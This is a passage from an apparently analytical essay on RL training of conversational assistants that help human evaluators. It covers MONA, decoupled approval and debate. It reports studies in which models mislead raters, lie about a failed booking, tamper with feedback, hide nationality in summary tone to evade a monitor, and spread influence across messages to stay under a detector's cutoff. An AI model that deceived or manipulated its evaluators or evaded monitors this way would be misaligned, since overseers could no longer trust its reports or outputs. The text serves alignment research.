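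2. The assistant's early messages change what she believes and what she asks next.
3. RL gives those early messages credit for the reward at the end.

If all three hold, training favors messages that steer the evaluator toward whichever ending pays best, whether or not they inform her.

Suppose the assistant opens the review of the pharmacy patch with two true statements: the patch uses a well-known caching library, and all the tests pass. The engineer relaxes, and the chance that she asks about the cache falls from 60% to 20%. If she asks, the review becomes the tedious cache test from the earlier example; otherwise, it becomes the pleasant tour. The table gives the average reward after a neutral opening and after the reassuring one, under each of the three possible rewards.

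| Reward | Cache test | Pleasant tour | Neutral opening | Reassuring opening | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.82 | +0.16 |
| Agreement with the trusted score | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| Improvement on her first score | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.20 |

An approval reward makes the reassuring opening more common, although both statements are true. The other two rewards make it rarer.

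### Which rewards create the incentive

The premise about the engineer's beliefs holds for all three rewards because it is about her, not the reward. It would fail for an evaluator who ran the same fixed tests on every patch and ignored what the assistant wrote, but such an evaluator would have no use for an assistant.

With any single reward for the whole conversation, every message shares the credit, since REINFORCE multiplies the update for each message by the same number. Better credit assignment would strengthen the incentive to open with reassurance. A value function that tracked expected approval would credit the reassuring opening directly with its gain of 0.16, whereas plain REINFORCE needs many noisy conversations to detect that gain. Scoring each message separately, as in MONA, is one way to stop messages from getting credit for later approval.

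The choice of reward matters most for the first premise. The assistant earns an approval reward by pleasing the engineer. It earns an agreement or improvement reward by moving her score toward the trusted one, so it gains nothing by leaving her wrong. The exception is an improvement reward when she records her first score after the assistant has begun to influence her.

Even an agreement reward doesn't distinguish a verdict the engineer understands from one she merely accepts. Suppose she only has to approve or reject each patch. If the assistant persuades her to defer to its opinion, she is right exactly as often as it is. If it shows her the evidence instead, she follows 95% of its correct opinions and catches half of its mistakes. Seeing the evidence therefore makes her right 86% of the time when the assistant is right 80% of the time, but only 93% of the time when the assistant is right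 95% of the time. Once the assistant is right more than about 91% of the time, an agreement reward favors winning her trust over showing her the evidence. She would then be unlikely to notice if a new kind of flaw made the assistant less accurate.

### A single answer can exploit the evaluator too

Training on single answers also rewards whatever the evaluator overrates, a problem Wei Dai raised in the comments under William_S's post. He argued that if the evaluator has weaknesses, long training will eventually sample an answer that exploits one, and the updates will then make that answer more likely. If one answer in a million is an exploit, 3 million samples have a 95% chance of including at least one.

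Wei Dai suggested quantilization as a possible remedy. A quantilizing model chooses at random from the best-rated share of answers instead of always taking the best. If it picks from the top 1% of the answers it would originally have given, no answer can become more than 100 times as likely as before, so the one-in-a-million exploit would turn up at most once in 10,000 answers.

William_S agreed that the problem exists and thought it also affects the imitation version of iterated amplification. He believed the plan was to make the rating system robust, though somebody still had to show this was possible. One hope was that the system could examine each new answer more thoroughly than the last. If its chance of accepting a misleading answer were 1% for the first and 1%/n² for the nth, the chance that it would ever accept one would stay below 1.7%. With a constant 1%, that chance would pass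 95% after 300 misleading answers. This hope depends on some finite amount of scrutiny being enough to expose any misleading answer.

His other hope was that the system could still work if it rejected many good answers to avoid accepting a bad one. For example, the engineer could reject every patch that adds caching unless the assistant demonstrates it with two test accounts. William_S gave both hopes "IOU status". The first hope suits an automated rater better than an engineer, who cannot keep increasing her effort.

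Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for the effect in people. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with rewards meant to imitate human judgments, to train one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write short programs. People then judged 250 outputs from before the training and 250 from after it, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. The first two rows of the table show results for the same reading task with different reward models.

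| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose while correctness barely changed. The programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not reduced their effort, but many wrong programs passed every test they wrote. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong, which supports basing the reward on a trusted score rather than on approval.

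However, the experiment has serious flaws. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, on ICLR Blogposts, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report that the training code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models didn't receive the stories, so they could judge an argument only by how plausible it sounded. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

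Chandna and colleagues repaired the reading-task setup that used the general reward model and switched to a newer language model. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they restored the shortened stories and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or test the other two setups, and they accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

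The human results therefore support only the conclusion that a model may learn to be persuasive when it can't find the right answer and the reward doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, which is narrower than the paper's title suggests. A developer could easily recreate these conditions by using a reward model that scores review transcripts without reading the patch. Wen and colleagues' evaluators, though, had no assistant and judged the worker's answer directly.

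### Tampering in a single step

The exploits that worried Wei Dai score well because the evaluator misjudges them. An agent can also interfere with the rating itself. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, call this tampering and show that it can pay even when the agent optimizes one step at a time. In the simplest case, the learner observes

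d̃ = δ(s, k) + c,

where δ(s, k) is the evaluator's true approval of action k in situation s. The distortion c depends on what the agent has just done, but not on which action she is rating.

Suppose the assistant chooses with equal probability between a useful explanation and flattery. The rater's true approval would be 0.9 for the explanation and 0.4 for the flattery, but flattery improves her mood, which adds 1 to her next rating, whatever she is rating. Her next rating is of the flattery itself, so it earns 1.4 and one-step training favors it. The assistant doesn't need to plan ahead for this to happen, because the flattery raises its own rating.

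Decoupled approval separates the message that the assistant sends from the message that the engineer rates. The model draws two messages independently from the same policy, sends her one and asks her to rate the other. The update is proportional to

d̃ ∇ log π(k | s),

where k is the message she rates. She has just read flattery half the time, so her ratings of both messages rise by 0.5 on average. The explanation now averages 1.4 and the flattery 0.9, and training favors the explanation. More generally, because c and k are independent, the distortion adds E[c] · E[∇ log π(k | s)] to the average update, and the second factor is always zero.

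Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two movable blocks encodes the feedback the agent receives, so the agent can raise its score by pushing the blocks.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RL over the whole episode | 78% | 1.0 |
| One-step approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
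| One-step approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback that the agent cannot affect | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row suggests that about 6% of episodes involve accidental contact with the blocks. One-step agents tampered when they came across the blocks on the way to the apples, but did not go looking for them. This supports the objection, because one-step training did not remove the problem. However, tampering was still far more common with whole-episode training. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of whole-episode training, since the standard agent also learned from ordinary rewards instead of approval. A pretrained network supplied the approval, so the experiment didn't test whether people can give such feedback.

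Decoupling would help only partly in a patch review. It removes the effect of a general good mood, but not the effect of a message that makes the engineer overrate messages like itself, such as "a careful assistant always writes at length". Uesato and colleagues call such actions "self-aggrandizing". They also assume that her approval is accurate apart from these effects, so decoupling wouldn't stop a misleading explanation from fooling her when she read it to rate it. The method also needs a rating for each message, so a developer can't use it with a single reward for the whole conversation.

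### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

The engineer misjudges the patch partly because she sees only some of its behavior. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyze what RLHF learns from such an evaluator. She sees some observations, forms a belief about what really happened, and prefers whatever looks best according to that belief. Let J be the true average value of a policy and J_obs its average value as it appears to her. If E⁺ is the average amount by which she overestimates and E⁻ the average amount by which she underestimates, then

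J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

Training maximizes J_obs. If it finds a policy that looks better to her than the best policy but is worse, then by the equation, E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger than under the best policy. This means E⁺ is higher, E⁻ is lower, or both. Lang, Foote and colleagues call a higher E⁺ deceptive inflation and a lower E⁻ overjustification. For example, the leaking patch looks like 0.8 to her but is worth 0.2, so if training prefers it to a safe patch that she judges correctly, her overestimate rises from 0 to 0.6.

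Overjustification means giving the evaluator accurate evidence of good work when that evidence isn't worth the time or disruption it takes to provide. Scott Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, gave a childhood example in an interview with Daniel Filan, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. When told to clean the house, he would carry the broom through the living room so that his parents could see him working, although this took longer and disturbed their television. An interactive assistant could similarly use half of the engineer's hour to prove that it had read every file. Emmons also explained that the definition of deceptive inflation doesn't depend on intent. It covers any behavior that an agent learns by trial and error because the behavior makes people's beliefs less accurate and earns a higher rating.

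Conversation could reduce the problem, and Lang, Foote and colleagues suggest letting the evaluator question the AI about whatever matters to the reward. They note that this requires a way to find out what the AI knows, which is still an unsolved problem. Their theorem also leaves out the case where the AI tells the evaluator what happened. A developer could treat the transcript as part of what she observes, and the equation would still hold, but the analysis does not describe how she reacts to an interactive assistant that chooses its words for their effect on her.

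### What a conversation adds

A conversation lets the assistant learn about the particular person who will decide its reward. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will rate it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that are common among annotators. If the annotator talks to the model, her replies reveal her own weaknesses. For instance, the engineer's second question might show that she trusts login checks.

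Their experiments show that training can produce this kind of targeting. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful habits, and only 2% of them would reward encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and to behave properly with the rest. It got its clues from a description of each user in the prompt, whereas the engineer's assistant would have to find them in her replies.

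A conversation also lets the assistant spread its influence over several messages. Suppose a monitor flags any message that raises the engineer's score for a patch by more than 0.1. Six messages that each raise it by 0.05 add up to 0.3, and the monitor flags none of them. Uesato and colleagues saw similar behavior in their 3D world. They trained a detector on examples of tampering and penalized the standard agent whenever the detector flagged tampering. The agent learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without reaching the detector's cutoff.

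Williams and colleagues found that filtering training data led to subtler behavior in a chatbot. In one of their settings, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. Training on user ratings taught the chatbot to claim that the booking had succeeded. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the lying stopped, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather, which might seem considerate to someone who read only that question.

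The judging model had trouble recognizing the harm in two of their four settings, which were also the two with conversations of two turns instead of one. The settings differ in too many other ways to show that length was the reason. The reward in these experiments was the sum of the users' ratings over the conversation, which is close to the approval reward. But the users were simulated, and they had problems of their own rather than a worker's output to judge.

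Training over many turns is difficult, which currently limits both manipulation and help. If misleading the engineer takes four particular messages, an assistant exploring at random will have as much trouble finding them as finding four helpful ones. Williams and colleagues tried training over up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two, which they attribute to unstable training. They expect manipulation to become more effective as training methods improve.

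### How much more a conversation persuades

Studies of political persuasion have measured how much conversations with an AI change people's views. The participants were not evaluators, and the AI's task was to persuade them, so the results show how much influence conversation can have but not what an assistant would learn to do.

Hackenburg and colleagues, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), had people rate their agreement with political statements relevant to the UK before and after talking to an AI. Other participants instead read a 200-word persuasive message by the same model. Conversation moved opinions 2.94 percentage points (41%) further than the message with GPT-4o, and 3.60 points (52%) further with GPT-4.5. This implies that reading shifted opinions by about 7 points and talking by about 10. A month after the GPT-4o conversations, 36–42% of their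 effect remained.

A conversation can contain much more than 200 words, so part of the gap may come from the amount of material rather than the back-and-forth. The engineer could also face more claims in an hour than she can check, even though she has the code in front of her and her job is to look for mistakes. AI is more persuasive than human experts in written conversation, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026).

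How much someone has learned from a conversation may not predict what she does afterwards. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and learning was associated with changes of opinion but not with signing. If patch reviews work the same way, a developer could not work out how far the assistant had moved an engineer's score by asking her what she learned.

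## Holding a conversation but rewarding each message separately

An assistant can hold a conversation without earning a reward for how the conversation ends. When a language model writes its third message about the pharmacy patch, it reads the patch and the transcript so far and answers a single question, which is what the assistant should write next. If the engineer scores each message by itself, and training credits each score only to that message, the conversation becomes a series of one-step problems.

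So interaction does not by itself lead to what Christiano called generic RL. It also takes a reward that reaches back to earlier messages.

| | The engineer scores each message by itself | The engineer gives one score for the whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
| One message | She reads one paragraph about the patch and rates it: a contextual bandit | The same case, because the paragraph is the whole conversation |
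| Several messages | She asks six questions and rates each reply as she reads it: six one-step problems | She asks six questions and scores the help at the end, and all six replies share that reward: generic RL |

Collecting six ratings is not enough, because it also matters what training does with them. Let rₜ be the rating of message t, hₜ the transcript before it and bₜ a baseline. Ordinary RL maximizes the sum of the ratings, so its update for message t is proportional to

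(rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T − bₜ) ∇ log π(yₜ | hₜ),

where T is the number of messages. The one-step update is proportional to

(rₜ − bₜ) ∇ log π(yₜ | hₜ).

Suppose an opening message relaxes the engineer, so that she rates each of the next five messages 0.1 higher. Ordinary RL credits the opening message with the extra 0.5, while one-step training does not.

Developers still need to collect new transcripts from time to time, because the assistant's own earlier messages change as it learns.

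One-step training also removes much of the work of finding someone to reply. A rater can read a stored transcript with a new third message and score that message without anyone continuing the conversation. A reward model can learn from these scores just as it would for a single-question assistant. But the rater has to recognize a good message before seeing how the conversation continues. In the four-turn example, needing 12 scored messages instead of 81 conversations depended on the same condition.

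### Approval-directed agents

Christiano described an agent of this kind in 2014. For each possible action, an approval-directed agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate that action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. In chess, it would choose moves that the overseer considers good, whereas a goal-directed agent would choose moves that win. The approval-directed agent's decisions are therefore limited by the abilities of whichever is weaker, the agent or its overseer.

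Christiano accepted this limit because he expected such an agent to fail less severely. If the overseer is tired and rates carelessly, the agent also works carelessly, but it doesn't pursue a wrong goal with all its ability. Rating whole sequences of actions would be riskier than rating single actions, since the agent could then look for a sequence that gradually persuades the overseer.

The ratings should also reflect how much is at stake. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that a login check protects a stored page, and expects the engineer to know whether it does by the time she rates the advice. It can advise her to skip the page, which saves five minutes, or to test it. If she gives 1 to whichever advice turns out better and 0 to the other, skipping earns 0.9 on average and testing only 0.1. If she instead gives 0.95 to a test that turns out to be unnecessary, and still 0 to skipping a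 page that leaks, skipping earns 0.9 and testing 0.955, so the assistant recommends the test.

### Follow-up messages to a saved state

Another forerunner concerns the assistant's memory. In Christiano's thought experiment HCH, a person answers a question with help from copies of herself, who can call on further copies. In the basic version, a copy receives one question and returns one answer. Strong HCH adds follow-up messages, which Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* calls internal dialogue.

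In this scheme, a person who sends a message receives a reply and a pointer to the helper's state just after replying. She can send a follow-up to that state, or go back to an earlier one and ask something else. Saved states do not change, so one line of questions cannot affect another.

A human helper can't return to an earlier state of mind, so Ought, a nonprofit that studied ways to break up reasoning tasks, suggests having a different worker answer each message. Each worker has 15 minutes and sees a written workspace that records the exchange so far. Anything an earlier worker knew but didn't write down is lost. An outside user can't return to an earlier state either, so for conversations with one, Ought proposes a new task for each turn, with a question that includes everything observed so far.

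A language model's saved state can be as simple as a transcript. The engineer could go back to the point after the assistant's second reply, ask a question she has since thought of, and compare the answer with what the assistant says now. As in cross-examination, she may have to hide some of the transcript from the copy she questions, to keep it from fitting its answer to earlier claims.

This arrangement determines what each worker sees but not how training rewards it. If a developer gave all six workers in a conversation the same final reward, the result would be generic RL, even though no worker remembered anything.

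### How MONA trains one message at a time

*MONA* combines one-step training with ratings that look ahead. The method comes from a team at Google DeepMind that included Rohin Shah, who took part in the 2019 thread. In ordinary RL, the agent learns to choose the action a in situation s that maximizes

r(s, a) + the expected sum of all later rewards.

MONA replaces the later rewards with an evaluator's judgment, so the agent maximizes

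rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a).

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the evaluator's approval, her estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. In the patch review, rᴵ would usually be zero before the verdict. The engineer would read each message and score it by how much she expects it to help her judge the patch. The training program would then split the conversation into one-message episodes, attach the scores, and run a standard policy gradient algorithm.

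Her predictions can help the assistant learn. In the earlier example with two possible openings, conversation-level training pushed an untrained assistant away from the better opening, about caching, because the assistant couldn't yet answer the follow-up well. Suppose the rater instead predicts how the review would go if an expert, who answers the follow-up well 80% of the time, took over after the opening. She scores the caching message 0.78 and the database message 0.5. The assistant learns the caching opening immediately, and ratings of its second message teach it to answer the follow-up. Until it answers well at least a third of the time, its reviews go slightly worse than they would with the database opening, because it raises a subject it can't yet explain.

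*MONA* proves in general that if approval equals the expected result of letting an expert finish the task, then perfect one-step optimization produces an agent that does at least as well as the expert. The method can therefore go beyond imitation, but only if approval is accurate.

MONA addresses only multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that takes at least two steps. A single flattering message can therefore still earn an undeserved score.

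### Tests in coding, loans and a small grid

In the first experiment in *MONA*, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a Python problem and then a program to pass them. A fixed language model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but it was not instructed to check whether they covered the problem. The reward for the program depended mainly on how many of those tests it passed. Ordinary RL and MONA used the same rewards at both steps, but ordinary RL also credited the tests with the reward for the program.

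After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary RL typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, all ten tests used a list that was already in order, and the program returned its input unchanged. Over ten training runs with each method, ordinary RL produced higher measured reward, but MONA produced programs that did better on held-out tests. The setting is somewhat artificial because the prompt told the model to be a bad programmer so that it would have room to improve.

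In an interview with Filan, David Lindner, who co-wrote the paper, explained why the model trained with MONA did not also end up writing trivial tests. If the rater had checked only correctness, trivial and thorough tests would have scored the same, so training would not have favored either. He thought the rater probably also slightly preferred thorough tests, but the team did not run a version without that preference. The result may therefore depend on a rater who slightly prefers an honest first move to the first move of a trick, even without recognizing the trick. In the patch review, if the engineer prefers a reassuring opening to a neutral one, MONA will reinforce the reassurance too.

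The second experiment is closer to an assistant that helps an evaluator. The model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. The data was deliberately biased so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, while comparing income with expenses predicted it 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

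MONA reached roughly this score in five runs. Ordinary RL scored higher, although a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality gave penalties below 0.002 on a scale of 1. The agent had hidden the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summaries. For a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, the summary described her debt-to-income ratio as very low when the application called her Welsh, but warned that she had very little disposable income when it called her English. Changing only the stated nationality sharply reduced ordinary RL's performance and left MONA's unchanged.

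The monitor may not have caused the secrecy. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary agent still hid nationality. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention it. The experiment is stronger evidence about what happens when a summary is rewarded for the decision that follows it than about the monitor's effect.

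The third experiment used a four-by-four grid in which the agent is meant to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. The episode ends when the camera detects a box going in, so an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can collect two rewards. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) checked the published training data and also tried approval scores from a learned model.

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
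|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The perfect approval came from a policy that already did the task correctly. *MONA* also reports a run in which the agent always blocked the camera at first, and training removed the habit. This suggests that the method works by changing what earns a reward, not only by keeping the agent from discovering the trick.

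Learned approval is closer to what an engineer could provide, but Heath's result is hard to interpret. The best run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. The approval model also learned from labeled examples of intended behavior and cheating, and an evaluator who can't recognize the cheating couldn't supply those labels.

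### What the evaluator has to foresee

The main drawback of MONA is that the assistant doesn't learn to send useful messages when the evaluator can't predict their value. Suppose the assistant can begin by explaining cache keys or by stating that the caching looks risky. A typical engineer rates the explanation 0.4, because it looks like a digression, and the direct statement 0.7. But the explanation leads to a correct verdict 85% of the time, and the direct statement only 60%. A conversation-level reward for correct verdicts would eventually teach the assistant to explain cache keys first, while MONA would teach it to begin with the direct statement.

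*MONA* illustrates this drawback with the 37th move in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought the move was a mistake and understood how good it was only after the game. An overseer who rewarded moves based on approval would probably have scored it badly. In Go, the rules determine the winner, so surprising moves are safe to reward. When the reward may be wrong, a surprising strategy that scores well could be brilliant or could be exploiting the error.

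The assistant could justify a message before the engineer scores it. Adding "You'll need this to see why one customer can open another's page" might raise the score for an explanation of cache keys from 0.4 to 0.8, but it could also raise the score for a useless digression. *MONA* allows such justifications but acknowledges that they make single-step reward hacking more likely.

Richard Ngo raised a related objection to myopic training in 2020, which Filan put to Lindner. An evaluator who imagines how a plan will turn out can be wrong, so even short-sighted training may reward a bad long-term plan. For example, the assistant could promise to go through the tests one by one, earn a high score for that message, and then change the subject in a later one. The engineer can mark down the later message, since the transcript shows the broken promise, but the promise keeps its high score. Lindner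 had earlier said that a superhuman system might make a bad strategy look good, but that he expected the strategies such systems find by default to look worse to people than plans they understand. His expectation seems plausible for elaborate tricks but less so for promises, which are easy to write and common in the text that models learn from.

Christiano's writing on reward design suggests that some of this drawback is unavoidable. An agent can't learn by trial and error about effects that take 40 years to appear, so its reward has to include the overseer's predictions of them. Her foresight therefore limits the agent's competence under any training algorithm. In the pharmacy example, accepting the patch could expose prescriptions months after the review, so a reward given for the whole conversation on the day of the review would also depend on a prediction.

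This argument is weaker for the conversation itself. The engineer's verdict comes within an hour, and training can run many conversations, so the assistant could learn by trial and error which explanations lead to correct verdicts. Christiano also lets the overseer see an action's short-term results before scoring it, while MONA excludes the results of the agent's actions from approval. His argument therefore supports predicting what happens after the verdict, but gives little reason to predict which message will help produce the verdict.

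The predictions don't have to be very accurate. In the grid, even with a lot of noise in the approval, the researchers found a training horizon that gave good performance without cheating. But when the noise was very high, MONA agents cheated more often than they did with no approval. Comparisons may also help. If the engineer's scores are typically off by 0.2, they can't reliably show a true difference of 0.05 between two messages. Christiano suggests asking which of two actions is better and by how much, in the hope that errors will be smaller when the actions are similar. The engineer could compare two possible next messages after the same transcript.

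### When results influence the scores

An evaluator who rates messages in advance may want to improve her ratings by checking what happens next. *MONA* lists six ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. The table adapts them to the patch review.

| How the engineer scores a message | Main problem |
|---|---|
| She predicts how the review would go if she finished it alone | She must be able to plan the rest of the review herself |
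| She predicts how useful the message will be if the assistant continues | The assistant misses strategies whose point she can't see |
| She asks a better predictor, such as a team of specialists | The specialists may foresee that a trick will work without telling her it is a trick |
| She finishes the review alone and scores the result | The message may push her into a mistake she doesn't notice |
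| The assistant finishes the review in a simulation, and she scores the result | With a perfect simulation, the incentives are similar to those of ordinary RL |
| The assistant finishes the real review, and the message gets the final reward | This is ordinary RL |

The coding and loan experiments used approval that didn't depend on what the agent did next. In a further loan experiment, the researchers scored each summary by the decision a frozen model (one that training did not change) made after reading it. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone because tone influenced the frozen model's decisions, even though this no longer set up the agent's own next step.

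An engineer's assistant would be in a similar position, because the engineer makes the final decision. Two agents can develop a private code while training together, but an engineer doesn't train alongside the assistant, so tone and emphasis are the more likely danger. The researchers found both problems in the ordinary RL agent. Early in training, its summaries worked nearly as well on a frozen model as on itself, which suggests that any reader might have responded to their tone and emphasis. Later, the agent became better than the frozen model at using its own summaries.

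Scoring each message separately is therefore not enough if the scores come from the end of the conversation. *CollabLLM* scores each message using simulated continuations, which is close to the fifth row of the table. The critic in *SWEET-RL* learned its scores from how earlier conversations ended, so a flaw in the measure of success can affect even the first message's score.

Whether outcome-based scores are harmful depends on what the final reward measures. In the loan experiment, the decision reward favored a bias that the researchers did not want. If the final reward instead measures the engineer's agreement with a trusted score, outcome-based scores would usefully show the value of explaining cache keys first. If it measures her own approval, they would again give the assistant an incentive to reassure her.

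A developer could also pass study results on to the raters. If a study found that explaining cache keys improves verdicts, the raters could then give such explanations higher scores in advance. They could first ask why the explanation helps, and reject a method that works only by making people trust the assistant. Nobody appears to have tested this compromise for assistants that help an evaluator, and it would be slower than letting RL find useful messages automatically.

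### Longer horizons

Training can also credit a message for some of what follows. With a horizon of K messages, the credit for message t becomes

rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₜ₊ₖ₋₁,

where k = K and the sum stops at the end of the conversation. A horizon of one is the one-step case, and a horizon as long as the conversation is ordinary RL. The version in *MONA* adds up immediate rewards within the horizon and uses approval to stand in for everything beyond it.

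In the grid, longer horizons generally improved performance but made the agent more likely to block the camera. When the researchers changed the grid so that blocking the camera took up to three boxes, longer horizons remained safe. A developer would therefore want a horizon shorter than the shortest harmful strategy, whose length is unknown. In the patch review, even a horizon of two messages could be too long, because it would reward reassurance in one message if that reassurance raised the rating of the next.

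However, shorter horizons are not always safer or less effective. *MONA* includes a small decision problem in which an agent looking one step ahead earns 91 in total and an agent looking two steps ahead earns −91. An agent with a short horizon can also arrive at a long harmful strategy by accident if its early steps score well for other reasons, as a friendly opening might.

Message length also matters, because MONA treats each message as a single step. If the assistant puts a ten-page argument into one message, it can reassure the engineer on page one and exploit her trust on page nine within the same step. Shorter messages would let her score the reassurance separately, but she would have to give more scores and predict the value of each piece before seeing the whole argument.

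## Experiments on evaluators with one-shot help and with conversation

A rater who scores an assistant's messages one at a time has to guess which messages lead to correct verdicts. Researchers can measure this directly by giving people, or weaker models standing in for people, different kinds of help on questions with known answers and counting the correct verdicts. In most of these experiments, the assistant is prompted but not trained, and very few experiments vary only whether the evaluator can reply.

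Many of these experiments use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Researchers often let the AI advisers read the text but hide it from the judge, so the judge resembles an evaluator who can't fully inspect the work. In a format called consultancy, one adviser argues for one of two answers while the judge asks it questions. Researchers usually assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time. In debate, two advisers argue for opposite answers. An adviser is partly a worker, because the judge evaluates the answer it defends, and partly an assistant, because the judge uses its arguments to decide.

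### Help that the evaluator can only read

The simplest help is a written critique. Saunders and colleagues tested critiques of summaries in 2022, and McAleese and colleagues tested critiques of model-written code in 2024. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, model-written critiques helped people find flaws in both, although the models sometimes reported problems that did not exist. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models write better critiques but produce work that is harder to criticize. A stronger assistant therefore doesn't guarantee better verdicts if the worker improves too.

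In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave human judges two rounds of written arguments from human debaters about QuALITY questions. The judges could decline to answer, and some had a stronger incentive than others to do so when unsure. The arguments made no significant difference to the accuracy of the answers they gave. Judges with only a weak incentive to abstain did slightly better without arguments, though that could be chance. An earlier single-round experiment also found no significant benefit.

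*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested written critiques with much newer models. A strong model solved a programming or logic problem and argued for its solution. In the debate version, the same model also acted as a critic, writing whether it agreed with the solution and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct, without asking questions. The table shows how much the judge's score changed when the critic was added. The score, macro-F1, averages how well the judge recognizes correct solutions and how well it recognizes incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

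| Task | Solver and critic | Judge | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points |

The first three gains are statistically significant. In those pairings, the judge approved incorrect solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. Reducing mistaken approvals is the more useful kind of improvement in training, because approving flawed solutions trains the worker to produce more of them.

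In the last two pairings, the critic was hardly better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. The judges also checked less once a critic appeared, and treated its opinion as evidence. The engineer reviewing the pharmacy patch could make the same mistake if she marked it down because the assistant said "caching error", without opening the file herself. With only five pairings, it's hard to know whether the weak critics or the passive judges mattered more.

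Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and removing the later rebuttals made no measurable difference. In preliminary runs, the researchers let the judge ask questions between rounds, found no significant effect on accuracy, and dropped the feature.

### Questioning a single adviser

Bowman and colleagues let people chat with an unreliable language model while answering exam questions and time-limited QuALITY questions. Participants did substantially better than the model alone and better than people without it. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the conversation caused the improvement, because a single written answer from the same model might have helped as much.

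*Confirmation bias* reanalyzes earlier evidence for simple protocols and concludes that the evaluators' own knowledge, which the models lacked, probably contributed to the gains. That advantage shrinks as models learn more. The paper's own experiments found no overall advantage for either simple protocol it tested. In the main experiment, people became more confident in the system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

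The paper also proposes comparing any protocol with simply deferring to the assistant. If an assistant is right 85% of the time and people who question it are right 80% of the time, their verdicts are less accurate than if they had deferred, even if the same people would be right only 60% of the time alone.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) compared two opposed advisers (debate) with a single adviser (consultancy). Human judges decided when to stop the discussion. With human advisers, the judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. With AI advisers, they were right in 78% and 80%, not a significant difference. The human consultants quoted the text more densely than the human debaters did, so a shortage of quotations doesn't explain their judges' lower accuracy. Michael and colleagues suggest that an opponent makes an adviser's claims more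 reliable, since someone who has read the text can contradict them.

Judges in the human debates were also somewhat overconfident. When they put the probability of their answer at 95% or more, they were right 88% of the time.

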